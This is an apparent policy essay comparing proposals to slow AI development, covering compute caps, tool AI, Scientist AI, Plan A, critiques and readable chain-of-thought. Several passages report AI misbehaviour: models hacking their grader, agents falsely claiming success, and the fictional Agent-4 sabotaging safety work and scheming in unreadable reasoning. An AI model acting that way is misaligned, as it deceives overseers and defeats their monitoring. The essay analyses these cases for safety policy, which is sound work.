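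Aguirre calls systems outside the danger zone tool AI. He admits that they can do harm, as a chainsaw can, but a chainsaw, unlike a pet tiger, doesn't have to be kept from acting on its own. To keep AI out of the zone, he would put fixed limits on both training and running it, though much looser ones than MIRI's.

| | MIRI draft | *Keep The Future Human* |
|---|---|---|
| No report needed | Up to 10²² operations | Up to 10²⁵ |
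| Allowed under oversight | 10²² to 10²⁴, with inspectors' approval | 10²⁵ to 10²⁷, with reporting |
| Forbidden | Above 10²⁴ | Above 10²⁷, including the computation used to run the model |
| Speed of a running system | No fixed limit | 10²⁰ operations a second |

The speed limit is about what 100,000 H100 chips can do at full power when running one system. It is needed because the same model can achieve more if it runs faster or in more copies. Aguirre would build the limits into the chips. A chip could be designed to connect only to chips on an approved list, or to stop after a certain amount of work until a regulator renewed its licence.

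These limits are meant to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and he doesn't expect them to keep AI out of the danger zone on their own. He accepts that a cap would have to be quite low to rule out general AI capable of serious disruption, and that it would weaken over time. He relies on the law for systems below the cap. A company whose AI had all three properties would be liable for the harm it caused even without proof of negligence, and in some cases its executives could face criminal charges. A company could avoid this by showing that its system lacked one of the properties or that people could reliably control it. Licensing would follow once governments had set up a regulator.

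In the next chapter, *Engineering the future*, Aguirre argues that tools could provide almost everything people want from AI. He says medicine doesn't need artificial doctors if human researchers have good enough instruments. He grants that some cures would take longer and calls this a real drawback. But he answers that humanity can still build general AI later if it proves worth having, whereas it can't undo a disaster.

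Aguirre also suggests combining several limited programs into a larger system whose parts work together in ways that people can follow. His approach tolerates some opaque reasoning inside a small part, provided that no part is close to general AI and people can see what passes between the parts.

### Whether tools stay tools

Autonomy is the easiest of Aguirre's three properties to add after a model is built. If a model only answers questions, a short program can prompt it for the next step towards a goal, carry out the answer on a computer, report the result and prompt it again. The model has not changed, but the combined system now acts by itself. Because the model was already capable and general, the system has all three properties, the combination Aguirre considers dangerous.

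MIRI's whitelist would not cover this, because it applies to methods that change a model's internal numbers and expressly excludes others, such as prompting. MIRI relies instead on keeping all new models too weak for such loops to matter. Aguirre's limits apply to whole systems, including the software around a model, so a company that ran its model in such a loop would have to count all the computation and could be liable for the result.

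This could work for models that companies run on their own computers, where they can see unusual patterns of use, but not for models that anyone can download. Aguirre says users can usually strip the safeguards from such models, and he would restrict which ones companies may release. Maintaining the distinction between tools and agents therefore depends on controlling copies of the models, which is much harder than enforcing a limit on chips.

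Companies also have a strong commercial reason to cross the line. Suppose a job takes 1,000 steps and a person needs one minute to approve each. The approvals alone take nearly 17 hours. A rival that lets the AI proceed unsupervised saves that time, and the saving grows as AI gets faster. Aguirre's liability rules are meant to outweigh this temptation, but a company might still take the risk if it expected to win the market before causing any harm, or to go bankrupt before paying for it.

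### Scientist AI and Safeguarded AI

Two research efforts aim to build very capable AI that lacks the dangerous kind of independence. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio (one of the founders of deep learning), Mindermann and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. The system would form theories about its data and use them to estimate how likely statements are to be true.

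Even a pure predictor could acquire something like a goal. If it forecasts that a bank will fail and people believe it, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure. A system rewarded for accuracy in the real world might learn to make predictions that help cause the events they predict. Bengio and colleagues propose training the AI towards an objective that doesn't depend on its effects on the world, or asking it only hypothetical questions, such as what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

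They also want to use the Scientist AI as a guard for other AIs. Suppose an agent proposes to delete some old files, and the operator accepts at most a 1-in-10,000 chance of serious damage. If the Scientist AI estimates the chance at 1 in 1,000, the agent may not proceed. The operator is still running an agent, however, and relies on the guard to foresee the consequences of plans that may be cleverer than anything people could devise. They further propose using the Scientist AI to help build superintelligence more safely. Bengio's plan is therefore a different route to very powerful AI, and someone who accepts MIRI's argument about deep learning would want to know why the guard itself deserves trust.

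Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded a more mathematical approach, the Safeguarded AI programme. People would describe the AI's surroundings mathematically and specify precisely what must not happen there. The AI would have to prove that its plan stayed within those limits, and a separate program would check the proof. For an electricity grid, the description might cover power lines and demand, and the limits might be safe voltage ranges. The checking program can be simple enough for people to understand, even if the AI is entirely unreadable. If this worked widely, it would remove much of the need for readable reasoning.

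Aguirre has high hopes for proofs of this kind, but *Keep The Future Human* described them in 2025 as possible only for fairly short programs and simple properties. AI has since become far better at writing proofs. Describing the world mathematically is harder, and a proof about a grid is only as reliable as the mathematical model of that grid. For an assistant that deals with people all day, nobody knows how to write down everything that counts as harm.

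The 2025 paper on Scientist AI proposes research rather than presenting a finished system. As of late 2026, no published test appears to show either approach doing the work of a leading AI agent at a similar cost. Both would be at a serious disadvantage in an open market because they add checks that competitors can leave out. If governments banned the most dangerous agents, the substitutes would only have to outperform people working with weaker tools. They could make such a ban less costly, but without one they are unlikely to outcompete those agents.

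### What Plan A's authors think of a full stop

Alongside Plan A, the AI Futures Project sketched Plan S, a complete shutdown. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, reports that the group's members sympathise with Plan S but don't recommend it, because they think it would be unstable and hard to win support for. In an online discussion, one member called it "a serious proposal" that might be better than Plan A.

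Their main doubt is how long a halt would last. In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, one of the plan's co-authors cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously degrading within ten years. If that risk stayed the same each decade, a halt would have a one-in-eight chance of lasting thirty years. Plan A faces the same risk, but it would use increasingly capable AI for safety research in the years before a collapse. A country that had stopped everything would resume racing with much less safety research done.

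The same post estimates the chance of a great future at 95% with ten years of a well-run Plan A, 50% with ten years of crude limits on computing power and 20% with no slowdown. By these estimates, even a badly designed slowdown is much better than none. But they are the guesses of one person, who helped write Plan A, and the crude limits are not quite a shutdown.

One participant in the discussion proposed making a shutdown last by having governments destroy many of the chips, the factories that make them and the machines inside those factories. Rebuilding might take 10 to 20 years, so the race would not restart immediately if the agreement ended. The AI Futures Project member thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about secret projects. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips would give little advantage under Plan A, where computing is abundant, but might be enough to build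 superintelligence first in a world with hardly any other chips. The participant replied that spies would probably discover such a project, and that chips may wear out after about five years.

Scher and colleagues also considered destroying chips, but decided against it because they believe inspectors can keep track of the chips, and because keeping them would let people continue to benefit from existing AI. The case for dismantling the chip factories is stronger if one doubts that inspectors can find small clusters, since hidden chips would eventually fail and nobody could replace them.

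Nate Soares, MIRI's president, sees Plan A as a possible way to reach Plan S. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written, because people and AIs working together on safety would probably settle on wrong answers. But he thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut AI development down. Governments could decide that later, since either plan would require them to start by finding the chips and agreeing to inspect them.

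## The case against aiming for slowness

Amodei, MIRI and the AI Futures Project disagree about how much to slow AI, but they all expect it to advance faster than society can adapt unless somebody intervenes. Some critics doubt this, and others think intervening would do more harm than the speed would.

### The pace society already sets

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think society already holds AI back. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call AI normal because, like electricity and the internet, it may transform the economy, but over decades. Researchers must invent methods, companies must turn them into products, and people and organisations must adopt the products and change how they work. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can go. Suppose a better way of reading medical scans takes two years of research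 and then eight years of product development, approval and retraining in hospitals. If AI did the research instantly, the benefit would still take eight years to arrive.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore reject the idea of a fast takeoff and consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, incoherent. To guard against catastrophe, they mainly propose resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm whichever AI causes it. For example, a government might pay to repair the software that hospitals and power grids depend on. The repairs would help against a careless American company, a foreign army or a teenager with a downloaded model, whereas a limit on American training runs helps mainly against the company. They also warn that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. In that case,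 the main harms would be familiar ones such as inequality, which could grow if only a few licensed companies had the best AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since conceded more to the other side. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they still think the speed of AI's effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. They say some of the industry's fiercest critics share its chief executives' belief that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle, and so focus on slowing AI down. Kapoor and colleagues would rather study the obstacles, for example by asking whether computers could do some of the testing if clinical trials delay new drugs. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but not that existing arrangements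 are worth preserving for their own sake. Their example is the resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

But the limits that slow AI adoption in hospitals don't apply inside an AI company. A company can use its own model for research without customers or a clinical trial, so capabilities could take off while the rest of the economy hardly changes, as Yudkowsky expects. OpenAI's agents were also able to attack Hugging Face without anyone there having to adopt them first.

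Building resilience also takes time. If hospitals need three years to replace vulnerable software, attackers' AI will improve in that time by three years' worth of progress at the old pace, or six years' worth at the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic. A slower takeoff would make the repairs more useful, and they would still matter if the slowdown failed. The main disagreement is about AI that can outplan the people defending against it, since someone who expects such AI soon can't rely on resilience alone.

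### Preparing to regulate without slowing anything

A government could also prepare to slow AI but wait to do so. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that democracies should spend almost unlimited money and effort on their ability to regulate AI, while doing next to nothing for now to hold companies back. They think a small chance of improving something as important as the Industrial Revolution would justify the spending, even if 95% of it were likely to be wasted.

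The proposed measures would place little burden on companies. Developers would report test results to the government, auditors would check their safety policies, and employees could disclose dangers without being punished. One proposed American reporting rule, which the government later abandoned, would in effect have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

Winter and Bullock don't want to restrict development yet because governments are bad at predicting technology. In 1992 the United States passed a law on home taping, which the personal computer soon made almost irrelevant. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a leading reasoning model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the underlying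 model. Bad rules are also hard to remove.

Opponents of slowing AI make two replies to the argument that any chance of extinction outweighs every benefit. Research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states, so restraint in democracies might not lower the risk. Powerful AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so delay could lead to catastrophe as well.

It is hard to know when to stop waiting. Winter and Bullock would regulate once the need became clear, but they also write that institutions tend to recognise exponential trends too late. An agency could have excellent information and still lack the legal power to delay a training run. Winter and Bullock suggest that lawmakers write rules in advance that take effect only if a specified event occurs. Davidson's proposed pause is a rule of this kind. It would begin if the pace of software progress doubled, and Anthropic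 may already have reached that point.

In practice this is close to what Carlsmith and the employees' letter recommend, since both also favor building the ability to slow AI development before deciding how much to slow it. Winter and Bullock differ mainly in how much evidence they would want first. They also judged in April 2026 that a treaty banning frontier development had no realistic chance in the near future, and so far they have been right.

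### Officials in charge of research

Any long slowdown needs somebody to decide which research is too dangerous. Séb Krier, who works at an AI company and used to work for the British government, made this one of his main objections to Plan A. The AI Futures Project quotes him at length in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. As Krier reads the plan, a small elite would decide which research is allowed, cap the world's computing power and collect the profits of artificial scarcity. He points out that past horrors came more often from states than from commerce. Any later government could abuse the taps on data-centre networks and the power to shut down 90% of training computation. He thinks the plan's inspections are designed to catch countries that cheat, and do little about officials who misuse their power.

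Krier also thinks that people learn about a technology by developing it, and that they would understand far less about AI today if they had paused at GPT-2. He prefers the usual trial and error, with precautions for a few dangers such as biological weapons.

The project's answer to that second point is convincing, because Plan A continues past weak models and leaves years for experiments on strong ones. Private companies would do the alignment work, and regulators would ban only the most dangerous practices.

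The project's answer is weaker on state power. It argues that the American government can already see into data centres, commandeer companies under the Defense Production Act and block models with export controls. Plan A would at least make the evidence for each decision public. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, it would also open up all AI research and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. But one reader of the exchange objected that using existing powers drains a president's political capital and may not survive in court. Permanent inspectors would face less resistance. Only a court or an electorate can end an abuse that publicity exposes, and Krier doubts that the Chinese state would let its public watch regulators at all. A member of the project conceded that more government involvement is a drawback for anyone who expects governments to handle it badly.

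According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A would at least leave phones and laptops unaffected, because it mainly regulates specialised chips such as the H100, which costs about $40,000.

Krier also objects that forcing companies to publish their algorithms would discourage them from inventing new ones. The project replies that this is intended, because once an algorithm exists, nobody can erase it, and a secret AI project could copy it. Both sides agree that Plan A would suppress some research, but they disagree about whether that is bad.

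Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan in *AI 2040* assumes the political change it depends on. *AI 2040* itself gives it only a 3 to 15% chance of happening.

A different worry is that companies will control the officials. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's proposed legislation "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. If testing and audits cost every developer $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a challenger with $200 million would spend a quarter. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* adds that companies can benefit without writing the rules, by influencing which risks get attention and whose expertise counts. The article compares AI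 companies with tobacco and fossil-fuel companies, though those industries played down the dangers of their products, whereas AI companies are warning about theirs.

The charge of self-interest fits some parts of Amodei's plan better than others. His proposed law would apply only to companies with the most advanced models, and its waiting period would hold back the leaders while others caught up. But testing and licensing could well protect incumbents by making it more expensive for new companies to compete. Even if the motives were bad, the warnings could still be true. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) suspect the calls to slow down are self-serving but still think dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

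### What a year of delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If a safe superintelligence could cure disease and ageing, each year of delay would result in many deaths that it could have prevented. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building it to risky heart surgery, which may kill a patient who would otherwise die of the disease.

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence lowered everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If the launch has a chance *x* of killing everybody, the average becomes (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below about 97%.

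He then allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which research shrinks the risk. His formula for the best launch date amounts to waiting until the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the threshold is about 19%. At that threshold, one more year of research would cut the risk by almost two percentage points. During the same year, 2.5% of people would die of ordinary causes, and about four-fifths of them would have survived a launch. The gain and the loss are each about 2%, so waiting longer has no net benefit.

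The waiting times in the table are Bostrom's. The second column follows from his formula.

| Risk removed each year | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

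Very slow safety research can be a reason to launch immediately, because waiting would reduce the risk so little. Long delays make sense only when the initial risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate rate.

In a more elaborate version of the argument, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after the first sufficiently capable system exists, because researchers can then study that system and use it to help with their work. On that assumption, the best policy is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei also thinks time is most valuable near the end, but Bostrom's version gives little reason to slow down before then and sometimes favours speeding up.

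Delay would also lower incomes. If AI raised economic growth from 3% to 10% a year, a one-year delay would leave incomes about 6% lower in every year after that. Bostrom points out that the poor, the old and the sick have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose. Winter and Bullock mention strict regulation of nuclear power as a possible precedent. They say it has probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution.

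Bostrom's result depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would raise the average remaining lifespan from 40 years to 1,400. He also considers a rise to only 60 years, which lowers the highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice from 97% to 33%. Using 60 years in his timing formula lowers the launch threshold from 19% to about 6% when research removes 10% of the risk each year. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait then grows from eight months to nearly eleven years.

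The calculation also counts only people who are already alive. Extinction would prevent all later generations, and anyone who gives them much weight would accept a longer delay to avoid it. Bostrom acknowledges that he leaves this out. In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic predicted that people would quote the paper in favour of acceleration even though, in the critic's view, it assumes away almost every moral and practical problem. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the paper's standpoint all things considered, but that complicated ethical questions may need to be studied one part at a time.

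A slowdown doesn't have to delay medical progress, either. Under Plan A, AI as capable as the most gifted humans would be working on cures throughout the long final delay. In Bostrom's own framework, the case against waiting is weaker when fewer people die in the meantime. He thinks it might make sense to postpone superintelligence for fifty years if people were confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five. MIRI's halt would allow exceptions for medical software but would keep new general AI weak, so the lives lost to delay count more heavily against it than against Plan A.

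### Which developers obey a limit

Limits on AI development hold back only the companies that agree to them or are within reach of a country that imposes them. In April 2026, DeepSeek said its V4 model was three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). If the leaders are six months ahead and stop for a year while DeepSeek continues at the same pace, DeepSeek will end the year six months ahead. If it is also less careful than they are, the pause will have left the most advanced AI with a more dangerous owner.

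Bostrom still finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use its lead to work on safety, because this needs no new authority and ends on its own once a rival catches up. He worries more about government moratoriums, which could drive research underground or into less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security could also move research into the military, where the public sees less of it and it is more likely to be used for destructive purposes.

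This is a good argument against a long slowdown by one country. It is weaker against Plan A or MIRI's agreement, which would bind the United States and China together. But both countries would then need inspectors powerful enough to find cheaters, and Krier's objection applies to those inspectors. Bostrom also lists a drift towards totalitarianism among the ways a pause could backfire. In a lighter agreement, both countries would suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that the biggest data centres were idle. This would require less enforcement but would also gain less time.

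### How an overhang builds up

A limit can also make the eventual takeoff more abrupt by creating an overhang. This is unused potential, such as idle chips or unexplored methods, that allows a sudden jump once the limit is lifted.

Suppose governments ban training runs larger than today's for two years, while factories keep making chips and researchers keep improving methods. Davidson cited yearly growth of fourfold in computation and 2.5-fold in the efficiency of methods. At those rates, companies would have enough chips after two years for a run 16 times larger, and each operation would achieve about six times as much. The first run after the ban could therefore have 100 times the effective computation of the last run before it.

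Without the ban, companies would have made that progress in several steps and released models along the way. People would have discovered some of the faults while the models were weaker and had time to adapt. With the ban, they may go straight to the much stronger model, but it does not arrive any sooner. At worst, people end up with the same model they would have had anyway, with less experience of the models in between and two more years of research on the older ones.

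At the same rates, the 90-day wait in Amodei's plan would create an overhang of less than a doubling. The overhang would also be smaller if companies stopped buying chips they couldn't use. If they bought only what they needed for today's training runs, only the sixfold improvement in methods would remain, and that would be smaller too if researchers needed large experiments to achieve it.

Governments could prevent the sudden jump by lifting the limit gradually. If they doubled the permitted size of a training run every two months, companies would need a little over a year to use up the hundredfold overhang. Plan A's rising ceiling works this way. MIRI would instead stop the overhang from building up by restricting chips and research as well as training.

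It would be hard to sustain a pause for many years without limiting research, because better methods would keep reducing the number of chips a forbidden model needs. Bostrom describes an extreme case in which a pause lasts until superintelligence can run on ordinary consumer hardware, at which point no government could control it.

Plan A may also create a labour overhang. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post about the plan doubts that millions of AIs could work at the level of top human experts for years without producing superintelligence long before 2040. The plan relies on regulators to stop the AIs from trying. If the agreement collapsed, those AIs would be immediately available to any country that wanted to race.

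### Whether rapid acceleration is coming

These drawbacks would be harder to justify if AI were not about to accelerate. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that it had found no significant overall speed-up in its AI research and that the risk of one was low for now. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the details in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026). AI had written more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed human work. The share that staff handed over entirely to AI had risen only from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. People still chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out why training went wrong.

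The report was based partly on a survey of just 12 senior staff. DeepMind also tracked its models with an index built from 92 tests, which rose 30% faster after April 1, by 0.118 points a month compared with 0.091 before. The difference was not statistically significant, so it may reflect chance or a real speed-up. A 30% increase would also fall at the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic. DeepMind's newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company put down to more investment and computing power.

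Seven weeks later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the company's models' abilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Google had released new models since the earlier report, so the situation may have changed. But Kavukcuoglu was promoting those models, and the press accounts of the interview include no measurement of the speed-up. For the period up to October, the earlier report is better evidence than the interview.

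*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of something closer to invention. The research group Epoch AI asked AI agents to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, yet the best of them achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement. According to the article's subtitle, AI will claim to have succeeded anyway. The test covered only one technique, so it is weak evidence of how often agents would succeed elsewhere.

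Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had agents write AI research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a separate Epoch AI test in which none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

AI could speed up research a good deal without inventing anything, because much of the work is routine. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

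The work that AI can't do would still limit the overall speed-up. If people spend a fifth of a project deciding what to try and interpreting the results, AI that did everything else instantly would make the project only five times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require cutting the human part to a tenth of the project's original time. Epoch AI's test is evidence that AI could not yet take over that part, but not that it never will. iXBT also mentions a report by Gladstone AI, for which specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind said they expected full self-improvement to begin within 3 to 12 months.

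The doubts about acceleration are therefore a much stronger argument against measures that would be expensive even if progress never accelerated, such as an immediate halt, than against a rule that takes effect only when auditors measure a speed-up. If progress at DeepMind is steady, such a rule would cost the company little more than the audits.

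## The claim that slowing favours AI that reasons in readable text

Some supporters of a slower takeoff think that developers in less of a hurry would be more likely to keep models that write out their reasoning. They also expect such models to improve more slowly and more visibly than opaque ones, so keeping them would further slow the takeoff.

If only the claim about haste is true, readable AI is a side benefit of slowing down. If only the claim about speed is true, a government could slow the takeoff by restricting opaque designs, but slowing it another way would not make AI more readable.

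### Christiano's case for agents built from readable steps

In 2023, Christiano linked the readability of AI reasoning to the pace of AI progress. The evaluation group that later became METR was deciding how much to publish about what language models could do. Some people in AI safety feared that publishing would help developers build better agents, which are programs that prompt a language model repeatedly to pursue a goal. Christiano thought faster progress on such agents might be harmless, or even good.

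An agent organising a conference might ask a model for a list of tasks, hand each task to another copy of the model and combine the results, all in ordinary language. An overseer can read every message and step in at any point. Christiano expected the model to choose steps that people would approve of, because it had learned from people what a sensible next step looks like. He also thought a model was more likely to deceive its developers the more complex the system they trained as a single unit. An agent like this gets part of its ability from the way people have arranged the steps, so it can do the same job with weaker and safer models.

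Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. Christiano argued that if they spent only millions on agents, and agents turned out to matter, a small extra investment could later produce a large jump in capabilities. He called this neglected potential "dry tinder". He guessed that improving agents enough to bring AI forward by one day would slow later progress by half a day, since developers would already have made the easy improvements. He also guessed that a day of preparation is worth about twice as much once AI is very powerful. On those figures, the half day gained later is worth as much as the day lost now. Because readable steps also have safety advantages, he tentatively thought faster progress on agents was good, though he would have hesitated to speed it up on purpose.

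This connects readable AI with a smoother takeoff, though not necessarily a later one. If Christiano was right, a slowdown that held back readable agents while other research continued could make the takeoff more dangerous.

### How training took over the steps

One commenter replied that developers would not build agents this way, because the fastest route was to train the whole agent end to end, setting it complicated tasks, rewarding success and letting training determine the steps. Such an agent need not divide its work in ways that people understand, and the commenter thought this was among the worst ways for AI to develop. The commenter also predicted that models would gradually start doing internally what they then did in writing. Christiano offered to bet that the gap between a model's snap judgments and its written reasoning would widen. He guessed that end-to-end training would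 make at most a marginal difference.

Each of them was partly right. Models do much better when they can write before they answer, and by one estimate this accounts for most of the improvement from the first reasoning models. But developers taught models to reason well through end-to-end training, which helped noticeably even when the models wrote no more than before. Elaborate hand-built agents have mattered less, because a model with a few general tools and a lot of training seems to get most of the benefit.

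So the readable text has survived, but people no longer design the steps. A current model writes whatever helped it earn rewards in training, in a language it first learned from people. Christiano had hoped, too optimistically, that agents might become as useful as humans before they seriously cheated on their tasks. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional forecast from the group that later wrote Plan A, mentions a real case in which OpenAI's models hacked the system that graded them. The researchers caught them partly because the models had written "let's hack" in their chain of thought, though people dispute how far they can rely on such text.

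Long reasoning stays in the text today mainly because of the transformer's architecture, which a developer can change. Even the defence of readable agents in the 2023 discussion included a plan to get good results with written steps and then train the model to reach the same results without them. That defence was made on the assumption that a model restricted to written steps would probably not be competitive.

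### What haste has to do with it

Suppose a company could make its next model 20% better by letting it reason in internal numbers, but could then no longer read the reasoning. If its nearest rival is three months behind and faces the same choice, the company may feel it has to accept the trade. But if both companies must stay under the same capability ceiling, neither gains a lead by accepting. Astral Codex Ten makes this argument for Plan A. Once companies care more about safety than racing, they have no reason to rush towards unreadable chains of thought, and overseers can keep monitoring the models' reasoning.

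However, a company may want an opaque design to save money as well as to win a race, because even a company at the ceiling earns more if it gets there cheaply. In the study that Raschka cites, looping cut training computation by 7 to 18%, and looping is only a mild step towards opacity. On a $10 billion training run, that would save between $0.7 billion and $1.8 billion, whether or not anybody was racing. A slowdown makes readable reasoning easier to afford, but a company still has to choose to pay for it or a regulator has to require it.

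### Safer-1 and the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario has two endings, one in which a fictional American company called OpenBrain keeps racing and one in which it slows down. By September 2027 its best model, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human. Agent-4 thinks in neuralese that even the previous model cannot follow. Researchers notice that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some safety tasks, as if it had been using its intelligence to spoil them. The evidence is inconclusive, and a Chinese rival called DeepCent is only two months behind. Somebody leaks the researchers' memo to the press, and in the slowdown ending a committee of executives and officials then votes 6–4 to slow down.

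OpenBrain starts by locking the memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 share. The copies now have to message each other in English, which weaker models can read fast enough to check. Researchers also isolate older copies and question each one about the same past work. The copies can't coordinate their answers, so they contradict one another, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down.

It then builds Safer-1, which must think in English. The researchers avoid training the written reasoning to look good. Safer-1 speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, so a year of progress takes about 18 days instead of 5. It still has bad goals, because its training is largely the same, but it can't plot much without writing the plot down. Researchers try different training methods, read the resulting reasoning and work out how to give the next model, Safer-2, the goals they intended.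 Readable reasoning also makes it harder for an executive to hide a secret loyalty in the AI.

In this story, slowing down leads to readable AI, and readable AI is slower. But a 20-fold speed-up is still a very fast takeoff, and the readable period lasts only a few months. By February 2028 OpenBrain has Safer-3, whose architecture resembles Agent-4's. People can't follow its reasoning, so they have to rely on Safer-2 to do it. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, four months later than in the racing ending.

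OpenBrain loses its lead even though this detour is short. It regains the lead because the President has five other American companies sell it most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. DeepCent has about 10%, and its leaders can't slow down without falling further behind, even though they suspect their model is untrustworthy. The model eventually betrays them. OpenBrain can use readable reasoning and still stay ahead largely because it has so many chips.

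The figures are guesses. The AI Futures Project describes the ending as a forecast that makes optimistic assumptions about alignment, and does not recommend it as a plan. The scenario illustrates how slowing and readable reasoning could go together, but it is not evidence that they would.

### Whether a readable model could do the job

Safer-1 has to be an excellent researcher while thinking in English. In autumn 2025 one forum writer tried to work out whether a model could do this, using METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. In the forecast behind *AI 2027*, a superhuman programmer must succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person a month, or 160 working hours. The writer took this to imply a time horizon of about 800 hours. Training a model to reason in text seemed able to multiply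 its horizon by at most 20, so the model would need a horizon of 40 hours before that training. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a horizon of about half an hour.

The writer estimated from the trend across six OpenAI models that a 40-hour model would take 6.6 × 10²⁹ operations to train. The world seemed to hold only enough text for about 2 × 10²⁷ operations, 330 times fewer. The writer concluded that the first superhuman programmers would either be opaque or have some unknown design that did more in each step and stayed readable. If they were opaque, OpenBrain would have to invent a new architecture before it could build Safer-1.

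This estimate is too imprecise to settle the matter. Its 95% range runs from 1.8 × 10²⁷ to 2.4 × 10³² operations, and the bottom of that range is within the limit on text. The writer also believed that reasoning training had few gains left and that progress would slow. METR later estimated that Anthropic's pace had instead roughly doubled by October 2026.

The doubling doesn't prove that readable models can keep improving throughout takeoff, because outsiders often don't know how a company's models reason. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes outside assessors who had to use a written questionnaire to ask AI companies whether their models' architectures allowed neuralese. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before the assessors saw them.

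The two claims about slowing are also in tension, because the more a restriction on opaque models would slow AI down, the harder it would be to maintain without a limit that binds everyone. Companies lose little by keeping readable models if opaque ones are only slightly better, but then keeping them hardly slows the takeoff. If opaque models are far better, as Agent-4 is in the scenario, insisting on readable ones would slow the takeoff a great deal, but companies would have a strong reason to refuse.

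Under a joint limit, a readable model also wouldn't need to be as capable. A company that must beat a rival needs the best AI programmer it can build, but with the limit in place, a readable model somewhat worse than that could still do years of useful safety research.

Being able to monitor a model may be a better reason to keep its reasoning readable than slowing AI progress is. Even if a readable model improves as fast as an opaque one, its developers can look for signs of trouble in the text. But a legislature learns nothing from text that only company staff can read, so the wider benefit also depends on what companies disclose.

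### Why Plan A prefers chips to new algorithms

In Plan A the readable period lasts for years. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligence to arrive in 2030 without the plan, ten years earlier than with it. Thomas Larsen, a member of the project, told Axios in *First look* (2026) that development should take perhaps a decade instead of a single year. During that time, the two governments try to make AI improve mostly through larger training runs and as little as possible through new algorithms.

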